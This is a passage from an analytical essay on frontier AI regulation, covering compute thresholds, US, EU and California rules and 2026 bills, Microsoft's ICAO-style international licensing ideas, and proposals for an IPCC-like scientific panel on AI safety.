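Efficiency is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below even the European threshold in about 15 months, and in two years it would take 10^26 ÷ 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On the 10,000 GPUs rented by Alder, the invented company in the earlier example, today's training run would last more than three years, while the run two years from now would last about 32 days. The rate may not hold for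 every dangerous ability, but even half that rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

A government could keep lowering the threshold so that it reliably covers a dangerous capability, but the threshold would eventually cover small companies too, which brings back the objection about startups. At the speed of Alder's chips, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model takes about 100 million GPU-hours to train, or $200 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend this much can afford a license. After two years of sixfold annual gains, an equally capable model would cost less than $6 million, and paying for outside testers and lawyers would be a serious burden for its developer.

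Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. By that account, a rule at 10^26 would have missed most of them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This supports one part of Smith's plan, because regulators need the figures from the developer or the datacenter if outsiders cannot estimate compute accurately.

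Capability thresholds avoid the efficiency problem, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. Smith wanted developers to give notice before a large training run, and only a measure like compute can trigger that requirement. A workable law would probably use both measures. Developers above a compute threshold would have to notify the government and test their models, and whether a model needs a license would depend on the test results. Even then, a small specialized model could escape testing because it falls below the compute threshold.

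### What governments adopted

Several governments adopted Smith's idea of treating the most advanced models separately. The main rules and proposals differ in what they require and in whether officials can stop a release:

| Rule or proposal | Models covered | Main duty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models that mainly use biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
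| EU AI Act, 2024 | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the European Commission can add others | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | None |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Daily fines for releasing a model without taking part |
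| US executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities, according to a classified test | Voluntary early access for the government | None |
| US Senate draft, September 2026 | The most advanced capabilities | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Officials could block unsafe models, and companies could go to court |

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 put some of Smith's reporting system into effect. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. Developers had to tell the government about large training runs, how they protected the weights and what their red teams had found. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. The order also told the Commerce Department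 to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, a requirement similar to Smith's KYC duty.

The lower threshold for biology partly addressed Smith's example of an academic whose small model could help create a virus. But a developer with alarming test results only had to report them, and could then release the model anyway. Because the rules rested on an executive order, the next president could cancel them unilaterally. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day, in January 2025.

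The EU's rules are harder to undo because they are in a statute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk." The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in this category. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Microsoft signed. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

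Developers can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, so these rules are not a licensing system. The Commission's power to add models below the compute threshold is still useful because it gives the law some of the flexibility Smith wanted. The act has separate rules for systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring. Companies must assess these systems before selling them, but they usually do the assessment themselves.

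California took a still lighter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because a rule for the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. It counts compute used in later training toward a model's total, and a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The state can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but the company largely decides what to put in it. The law firm Pillsbury lists New York as another state with laws on frontier models.

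### Back towards licensing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to submit models for testing before deployment, to see whether people could use them as weapons or lose control of them. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the Energy Department would use the results to advise on future regulation. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports a penalty of $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the testing.

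The bill's testing requirement is closer to a license than anything in the earlier laws, because releasing an untested model would be illegal. But developers would only have to take part in the tests, whereas a license would also depend on the results. The bill also kept the 10^26 threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, according to Kaplan.

The Trump administration had resisted anything that might slow AI down, but on June 2, 2026 it issued an executive order because advanced models posed a risk to cybersecurity. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." This gave the United States a threshold based on capability, as Smith had wanted. The developer of a covered model can volunteer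 to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, but the order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

Less than two weeks later, the administration found another way to stop a release. It used export-control law to prohibit any foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that officials then pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release and limit early access to government-vetted partners. Both restrictions had eased by early July.

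Smith thought that the government was right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but that its only regulatory tool was export controls. In his account, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and turned to export controls when it refused. Legal experts doubted the move would have survived a court challenge, because Congress had not designed those controls for models that anyone can use over the internet.

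For Anthropic, the effect was much like losing a license. But under a licensing law, the company would have known beforehand what it had to show, and probably how to appeal. In October 2026, the administration's detailed framework for reviewing models was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as licensing in practice and noted that the public did not know which models it covered. The episode seems to me to support Smith's side more, because refusing to pass a licensing law had not stopped the government from blocking models, though an opponent of his plan could reasonably conclude that governments will misuse any power to block them.

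In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give officials this power openly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms, which came from unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The senators had not published the bill's text.

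Under a license, a developer can't release a model until the agency approves it. The Senate draft would instead give the government a power to block, so the developer could release the model unless officials objected. This would suit companies worried about waiting for approval, but a slow agency would let a dangerous model through. It would also work badly for open weights, which the government would have to block before anyone downloaded them.

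In the House, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill closer to Smith's safety brake. It would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Smith had wanted brakes only for systems that controlled critical infrastructure, whereas this bill would apply them to the models themselves.

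The Senate negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers and government experts to test and verify the developers' models together. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund went further than that in a letter of September 16, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. It asked for binding government standards and for independent auditors to check the models. It also opposed the draft's plan to override state AI laws, because Congress might replace strong state rules with weaker federal ones.

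The bills had little support from House Speaker Mike Johnson or President Trump. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

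## June to December 2023: Smith's international proposals and the aviation model

Smith wanted licensing to give countries with similar aims a basis for cooperation, but in the May blueprint he said little about what they would do together. He added detail on June 29, 2023, in a speech in Brussels and in a chapter for a Microsoft report on AI in Europe. There he proposed a voluntary international code and compared regulating AI with regulating aircraft.

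### The bodies Smith named

Smith named ICAO twice in the Brussels chapter, first as a precedent for mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's safety approvals. Countries already do this for aircraft under ICAO's common standards, so an airliner can fly between Brussels and New York without being refitted.

His second mention is the closest he came to proposing a new international body. He wrote that high-risk AI systems "could require additional international regulatory agencies" and gave ICAO as an example of a model for them. He was referring to systems that control critical infrastructure or could cause serious harm, such as violations of fundamental rights. He did not say how many agencies there might be, which countries would join or what powers they would have.

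It is odd that Smith attached the idea to high-risk systems rather than to the highly capable models. A program that controls a city's water supply stays in that city, while anyone with access to a model's weights can easily send them abroad. The case for an international body is therefore stronger for the models. Still, a company that sold the same water controller in thirty countries would save money if they all accepted one set of tests.

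Microsoft also published editions of the blueprint for individual countries. *India's AI Opportunity* (Smith, 2023) introduced the Indian edition in August, which combines policy suggestions with case studies of AI projects in India. A Japanese edition followed in the autumn and a British one around the end of the year. Much of the text is the same. In his foreword to the Japanese edition, Smith repeated the point about mutual recognition, using the example of an airliner flying from Tokyo, but left out the proposal for new agencies. In the British edition, he used a flight from London as the example and again suggested agencies modeled on ICAO. That edition also retained Microsoft's promise to test its systems before the EU's AI Act took effect, although Britain was no longer in the EU.

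Smith did not mention the IAEA or CERN in the May blueprint, the Brussels chapter, the foreword for Japan or the chapter for Britain. Both institutions had come up at the Senate hearing nine days before the blueprint. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), he and Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, recalled that these institutions had started to come up in policy discussions in 2023, which made them curious to learn more.

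In the May blueprint, Smith came closest to proposing a shared laboratory like CERN. He supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American pool of computers, data and software for academic researchers, and said Microsoft would welcome extending it to universities in Japan, Britain, the EU and other like-minded countries. He called this a multilateral research resource, but it would have started as an American program open to foreign universities rather than a laboratory its members owned jointly.

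### The voluntary G7 code

Smith's main international proposal in Brussels was a voluntary code for the G7. The G7's leaders had promised in Hiroshima in May to discuss AI governance, and at the end of that month the United States and the EU had announced work on a voluntary code of conduct. Smith supported both efforts and wanted India and Indonesia to take part. He saw the code as a temporary measure until the AI Act and other laws took effect, and as a way for countries to agree on principles.

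He set three requirements for the code:

- It should build on the principles for trustworthy AI that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had already developed.
- It should give regulated developers a way to attest that their systems are safe according to internationally agreed standards.
- It should let countries recognize each other's findings on compliance and safety.

Smith also wanted the code to include safety brakes, licenses for highly capable models and duties for the operators of AI datacenters. In effect, he was asking other governments to adopt the main parts of his American plan. He added that they should consider a database of high-risk systems like the one in the AI Act.

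The code would have been voluntary only for governments. A country could choose whether to sign it, but signatories would then incorporate it into their national systems, and companies cannot treat a license as optional. It is hard to see how the whole code could have worked as a temporary measure, because Smith wanted countries to act before their formal laws were ready, and most governments need a law before they can require a license. In the meantime, companies could have built safety brakes and published statements about their own testing, which would have been useful but dependent on their goodwill.

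A developer's attestation is also weaker evidence than a regulator's approval, because the developer is vouching for its own product. France could reasonably rely on an American agency's finding that a model was safe if French officials had studied how the agency worked. It would have less reason to rely on OpenAI's word. If countries had adopted the code without the licenses, they would have had few official findings to recognize. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023.

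### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO was a natural example for Smith because it has produced detailed safety rules that most of the world follows. It grew out of the Chicago Convention, a treaty that countries signed in December 1944, and now has 193 member states. All of them belong to its Assembly, which meets every three years and elects a Council of 36 states. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, the outside specialists who wrote the aviation chapter in Microsoft's volume, describe how a new standard comes about:

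1. The Council refers a safety problem to the Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 members. Member states nominate them and the Council appoints them.
2. One of the commission's 17 technical panels studies the problem and may draft a standard. The experts on these panels are supposed to give technical advice, not to represent their governments.
3. The commission reviews the draft, decides whether the standard is needed and completes the text.
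4. The Council votes. Adoption requires two-thirds of its members, or 24 of the 36.
5. Member states have three months to object. Unless a majority of them do, the standard takes effect four months after the Council's vote.
6. Each country puts the standard into its own laws and regulations.

A standard adopted by the Council takes effect unless at least 97 of ICAO's 193 members object. Any country can still notify ICAO of a "difference," which means that it intends to depart from part of the standard. Countries have a good reason not to do this for long, because others may eventually refuse to approve their airlines.

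ICAO also issues recommended practices, which countries only have to try to follow. Its standards include ones for flight data recorders, the transport of lithium batteries, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with a nearby aircraft. In the May blueprint, Smith had cited collision-warning equipment as a precedent for his safety brakes because it makes flying safer but leaves the decisions to the pilots. He did not mention that an international standard covered it.

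Turning a standard into national law can take much longer than four months. When ICAO adopted a standard on aircraft engine emissions, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to write its own regulation. US agencies usually have to publish such rules in draft and consider public comments, which can delay the final rule.

### Mutual recognition

Countries accept each other's aircraft partly because they share common standards, but they also need some basis for trusting each other's regulators. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), Chinese law, for instance, recognizes a foreign certificate of airworthiness if it was issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. The United States and the EU went further in a bilateral agreement, declaring their aviation rules compatible enough for each to accept the other's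 approvals and findings.

Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer from the earlier example, has an American license for its model and wants to sell access to it in Europe. If the EU followed the Chinese approach, it would accept the license as long as the American requirements met an international minimum. If it followed the transatlantic agreement, European and American regulators would first compare their rules and testing methods in detail, then rely on each other's results. Alder would avoid a second round of tests either way. The EU would probably still want to check for itself anything the American license did not cover, such as whether the model discriminated against job applicants.

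Smith's plan for 2023 is closer to the agreement between the United States and the EU than to ICAO. Almost every country belongs to ICAO, including China and Russia, but Smith wanted to start with the G7, India and Indonesia. A small group can agree sooner, especially if its members already have similar laws. However, mutual recognition within such a group would do nothing about a dangerous model from a country outside it, unless the members also agreed to keep that model out.

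### How countries enforce aviation standards

ICAO audits its member states to check whether their laws and regulations meet its standards, and it publishes the results along with any serious safety concerns. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. National authorities supervise the airlines and airports.

ICAO and its members also help countries fix the problems that audits find. According to Trager and colleagues, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit of the country.

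The penalties come from other countries. For example, individual governments decided whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The EU keeps a blacklist of airlines with serious safety problems and bans them from its airports. In the United States, the FAA audits other countries' aviation authorities and puts each country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards or Category 2 if it does not.

In May 2021, the FAA moved Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight codes, a common arrangement that brings an airline passengers from its partners. The FAA gave Mexico's aviation authority technical help and restored the Category 1 rating in September 2023, lifting both restrictions.

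The FAA had found fault with Mexico's government, but the country's airlines lost business, which gave them a strong reason to press the government for better oversight. The penalty was also mild enough to keep in place for two years. The United States might have been reluctant to impose or maintain a complete ban, which would have stranded passengers and hurt American companies.

The FAA's penalty against Mexico was effective partly because the United States is the world's largest market for air travel. A similar decision by a small country would have cost Mexico's airlines much less. ICAO supplied the standards, which made the decision harder to dismiss as protectionism, but the FAA did the audit and imposed the penalty. If countries copied this system for AI, a few governments with large markets would do most of the enforcing.

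### Certifying countries for AI

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed such a system, in which an International AI Organization would certify legal jurisdictions, such as countries, rather than individual companies or models. Two of the twelve authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked at Microsoft, but the report did not necessarily represent their employer's views. The proposal covered only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

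To get a certificate, a country would need laws that met the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country the specialized chips that developers need.

| | Aviation | The proposed system for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | ICAO | The International AI Organization, working with national regulators |
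| Who supervises companies | National aviation authorities | National AI regulators, or the organization if a country asks it to |
| What the international body checks | Countries' laws and oversight | Countries' laws and their ability to enforce them |
| What happens to a country that fails | Other countries may restrict its airlines | Other countries bar imports that depend on its AI, and may stop selling it chips |

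One version of the standards would require each country to license large models, the companies that train them, and large datacenters. This is close to Smith's plan but adds a separate license for companies. Trager and colleagues suggested example thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a datacenter.

The datacenter and model thresholds are quite consistent with each other. At the speed assumed for Alder's chips, 1,000 of them perform 10^17 operations a second and would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations. A datacenter just below its threshold would therefore have to run for nearly four months to train a model that needed a license. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about 28 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Trager and colleagues recognized that regulators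 would have to keep adjusting the model threshold.

International agreements often fail because punishing violations is a burden each country would prefer to leave to others. Trager and colleagues proposed making punishment a condition of certification. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its laws, so enforcement would happen unless governments acted to stop it. They conceded that this stricter version would be harder to start. It might also unravel if an important market left, since the other members would then have less to lose by leaving too.

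Each country's own regulator would deal with its companies, so foreign inspectors would not normally need to enter AI laboratories. This is an important advantage over an agency with its own inspectors, like the IAEA, because the United States would be unlikely to let officials from rival countries examine the algorithms of its leading developers. Smaller countries without the money or staff for a regulator could ask the international organization to monitor their companies.

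The import rule seems too broad, though. The FAA restricted only new Mexican flights, whereas the AI plan could stop a country from exporting a car because an engineer had used an uncertified model to design one of its parts. As more companies use AI for ordinary work, the ban would come close to a general trade embargo, which governments would hesitate to impose for a fault in a country's AI regulator.

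A ban on importing goods designed with uncertified models would also be difficult to enforce. Auditors already trace certified timber through its supply chain, and Trager and colleagues note that similar methods exist for digital files. But a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car part which model helped design it. A ban on selling uncertified models, or services built on them, would be easier to justify and check.

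### Aircraft and model weights

Aviation rules work partly because aircraft are easy to find and stop. An aircraft is registered in one country and has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect or ground it. Model weights are much harder to stop. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes them, a person in a certified country can download them and run the model on a rented server. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

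Models also change faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type for decades, while AI developers may release a new version every month or two. Even if experts could agree on a standard at once, it would take four months after the ICAO Council's vote to come into force. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 45% in those four months, and by a factor of about 65 over the 28 months of Mexico's downgrade.

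An international body could keep its main standards useful for longer by leaving numbers out of them. ICAO's safety management standards, for example, set out responsibilities and procedures for airlines and regulators. An AI standard could likewise require developers to test a model for certain dangers before release and to report serious incidents. A technical panel could revise the tests and thresholds more often, without a Council vote each time, but governments would have to give the panel a good deal of power.

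Governments can also control things that are harder to copy than weights, such as advanced chips. Altman had pointed out to senators that the supply of these chips was narrow. Trager and colleagues recommended exploring a register that would give each chip a unique number and record its owner, much as countries register aircraft. A certified country could require its datacenters to refuse unlicensed developers and report large training runs, as Smith had proposed for the United States.

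Access to markets would also give most commercial developers a reason to want their home country certified, just as Mexico's airlines wanted the FAA to restore the country's rating. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it to businesses in the United States and Europe. Those businesses have contracts, accounts and lawyers, and few would knowingly build a product on a model that was illegal to import.

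This would not deter a thief, a government that kept a model for its own use, or a developer that gave away its weights and did not care about foreign sales. In these cases, countries would have to rely on datacenter security and chip supply controls, which both help more before someone copies a model than afterwards. The aviation model is therefore a reasonable way to regulate companies that sell AI but a poor way to contain a dangerous model that has already spread.

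It would also need the most powerful countries to agree. Every government wants fewer air crashes, and ICAO has done its best work on safety. Heffernan and Schwartz show in Microsoft's volume that ICAO has struggled where governments' interests differ. The EU grew tired of waiting for ICAO to limit aircraft emissions and created its own scheme, which it wanted to apply to foreign airlines. ICAO then reached a compromise, but China and Russia declined to join the voluntary first phase. After the September 11 attacks, countries increasingly set their own rules on aviation security. Governments see advanced AI as a matter of economic and military power as well as safety, so negotiating rules for it may be more like these disputes than like agreeing on the standard for flight recorders.

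Trager and colleagues similarly wrote that the great powers' interests differed more over AI than over aviation. They were unsure whether the new organization should belong to the United Nations, and they suggested that a smaller group of countries might have to start it. But they thought the great powers shared an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from small groups that might threaten them. Julia Morse, who wrote the chapter on international organizations in Microsoft's volume, recommended starting with subjects countries broadly agree on, such as preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons. A standard that only tested models for that danger would cover far less than Smith's plan, but China might be willing to sign it.

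## October 2023: Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal for a scientific panel on AI

Countries will find it easier to negotiate standards for AI if they first agree on what the technology can do. In a Financial Times article on October 19, 2023, Suleyman and Schmidt proposed an international body to determine this, the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). They modeled it on the IPCC.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, published a fuller version with five more authors. They were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president; Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group; Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; the historian Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Suleyman was still at Inflection AI, so neither text was a Microsoft proposal. Both came out just before the AI Safety Summit,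 which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2.

### How IPAIS would work

In the article, which Suleyman's website reproduces, he and Schmidt warned against rushing to regulate AI before lawmakers understood what it was and where the greatest risks lay. The panel would regularly tell governments which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and where the technology might be in three years. It would also give early warning of new dangers.

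Computer scientists and other researchers would run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. Suleyman and colleagues wanted experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society around the world. They limited the panel to safety and security because they considered these the most urgent problems, and left everything else to other bodies.

The panel would have no power to regulate. It would track policies for reducing the risks of AI, but would not propose policies or do primary research. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that avoiding both would keep the panel cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

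The Carnegie text makes one exception to this. Where experts had no agreed way to measure something about AI, the panel would help to produce one. This might have mattered more than the reports, because Smith's licensing plan lacked a standard for judging which models were dangerous. If governments had accepted the panel's tests, the panel would have influenced which models needed a license, even though it could not grant licenses. It would also have been harder for the panel to stay out of politics, because developers and governments would have cared a great deal about which tests it chose.

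Companies held much of the evidence the panel would need. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so they felt comfortable sharing details. If a company refused, the panel would have to rely on public information.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, finds that its new model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and tells the panel in confidence. The panel could warn governments that such a model exists, but it might have to leave out the test results and Alder's name. Governments would then have to trust the panel without seeing the evidence. A rival whose tests revealed a greater danger could withhold its results from the panel.

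Two of the seven authors, Suleyman and Amodei, ran companies whose models the panel would have assessed. This gave them useful knowledge, and their support might have persuaded other companies to cooperate. The seven wanted the panel to be free of commercial bias, but they did not propose a limit on members from AI companies or a rule about members' shareholdings. They also did not say how often the panel would report or who would choose its members. They listed long-term funding, the governance structure and broad international support as matters for further discussion.

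### The wider plan with Bremmer

The scientific panel was part of a larger scheme that Suleyman and Bremmer had published in August 2023 in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. They wanted three international arrangements. A body like the IPCC would establish the facts. The United States and China would negotiate limits to prevent an AI arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with nuclear weapons. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modeled on the Financial Stability Board through which the financial authorities of major economies coordinate, would deal with AI that threatened to disrupt the wider world.

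In December, Suleyman and Bremmer repeated the principles behind the scheme in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They said rules for AI should be precautionary, quick to change and aimed at specific risks. The rules should also include technology companies, which in their view already held much of the power over AI, and should have no gaps, because a single country or company outside the system could undermine it. IPAIS was by far the easiest part to set up, since a country could join it without giving up anything.

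Suleyman also wanted stronger domestic rules. In September 2023 he argued for government licenses for powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, and gave aircraft as an example of a technology that strict licensing had made very safe. He agreed on this with Smith, who became his colleague six months later. He added that he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than regulate too late. This is hard to reconcile with the warning against over-regulation that he and Schmidt published a month later, though he may have thought that lawmakers needed better information to write a good licensing law.

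### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. Scientists write its reports as volunteers while keeping their usual jobs, and a report goes through roughly these steps:

1. The governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate experts. A group of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors from among them.
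3. The authors review the published research and write a first draft, on which other experts comment.
4. The authors revise it, and both experts and governments comment on the second draft.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until everyone accepts the wording. The authors can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

A complete IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, though the IPCC publishes shorter special reports in between. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and answered about 78,000 comments.

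Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, explains the reason for this procedure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments listen to a scientific body if they have had some say in its work, but too much say makes the science less credible. The IPCC therefore lets governments set the questions and approve the summaries, and leaves the assessment of the evidence to scientists.

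| | IPCC | IPAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | AI capabilities, their likely progress, and risks to safety and security |
| Members | Governments, which bring in scientists to write the reports | Experts from around the world, with the method of choosing them left open |
| Evidence | Mainly published research | Public information, and whatever companies agree to share |
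| Own research | None | None, except for helping to create new measures |
| Role of governments | Agree on outlines, comment on drafts and approve summaries | None in the findings |
| Reports | A full assessment every five to seven years | "Regular", with no interval given |
| Policy | Describes options without recommending any | Keeps track of options without recommending any |

IPAIS would have had the same purpose as the IPCC but followed little of its procedure. The biggest difference is that Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal gave governments almost no role in the findings.

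### Where climate and AI differ

A report on AI that took as long as the IPCC's would be too out of date to be useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN has since set up, gives the example of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. The best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An assessment started in January 2025 on the IPCC's schedule would come out in 2030 at the earliest.

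Annual reports would be much better but still slow. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of between three and eight between annual reports. The proposal did not commit IPAIS to a schedule, so it could have published more often, but it would have had to give up some of the review that makes the IPCC's reports hard to dismiss.

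A more serious difference is where the evidence comes from. Climate scientists rely on satellites and weather stations, many of them public, and anyone who doubts an IPCC finding can look up the studies behind it. AI companies can keep their test results secret. Private companies made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A body that only reviewed published research would often know less about a new model than its developer did. Suleyman and Schmidt were right to make company information central to their plan, but its weakest point is that it relies on companies to share that information voluntarily.

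AI experts also disagree more than climate scientists do now. When Generation Lab surveyed 213 AI experts for Axios, only 19% were confident that humans would stay in control of AI. But the IPCC did not start with a consensus either. In its first report, in 1990, it thought clear detection of human-made warming was probably at least ten years away, and it became more certain as evidence accumulated. An AI panel could begin by recording what experts disagreed about and what evidence would settle it. It might take longer than the IPCC to reach agreement, because climate scientists had well-tested physics to work from, while AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

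Requiring government approval lets a country weaken or delay a sentence it dislikes, and Oweke notes that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more political. However, a government that has accepted a summary line by line cannot easily call it wrong afterwards. Without this approval step, IPAIS would have published faster and more freely, but any government could have ignored its reports. IPAIS's approach is probably better for AI, because an approved report that comes out years late would not help anyone decide about current models. Governments could still have nominated members or suggested questions, which would have given them some stake in the results without a veto.

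### The market objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, opposed the idea after Schmidt repeated his call for a panel. CEI's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* argues that market forces will handle a field as dynamic as AI much better than state planners.

Suleyman and Schmidt had partly answered this already. Their panel would not plan or regulate anything, and they too had called demands to "just regulate" simplistic. A critic might reply that governments would use the panel's findings to justify new rules. Suleyman and Schmidt would probably have agreed, since they wanted those findings to be the basis for sensible regulation. But the findings could also show that a feared risk was small, and so help prevent a bad law.

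Markets also depend on reliable information. A hospital choosing between two AI models would benefit from test results that neither developer had selected. Competition alone is unlikely to supply such results, because a developer has good commercial reasons to publish its best results and leave out the worst. The objection is stronger against the rest of Suleyman and Bremmer's scheme, in which an international board would have managed the effects of AI.

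### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit, two weeks after the Financial Times article, the attending countries commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. It is hard to tell how much the IPAIS proposal influenced this decision. Others, including Senator Coons at the May hearing, had already made the same comparison, and the British government had been planning the summit for months.

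Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. He and his colleagues finished an interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international summit on AI. They also published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because the field was changing quickly.

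More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which describes itself as a synthesis of the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The experts had full discretion over the content. According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Neither the panel members nor the writers endorsed any policy.

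This is close to what Suleyman and Schmidt had described. Scientists write the report, it concentrates on safety, and governments can comment but cannot veto a sentence. It comes out about once a year, far more often than an IPCC assessment.

However, it is a series of reports with no permanent international organization behind it. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the UK commissions it and provides a secretariat inside its AI Security Institute. The institute also tests advanced models, so the secretariat's staff work near experts. But the report depends heavily on one government, which could lose interest or cut the budget. IPAIS was supposed to have stable and independent funding. China and other countries backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, declined to do so after supporting the previous one.

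### The UN panel

The UN's panel began with an advisory body that the secretary-general convened in 2023, with Bremmer among its members. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) report in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that in 2024 the advisers recommended an independent scientific body and a policy dialogue. UN members accepted the idea in September 2024 and agreed on the details on August 26, 2025, in the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

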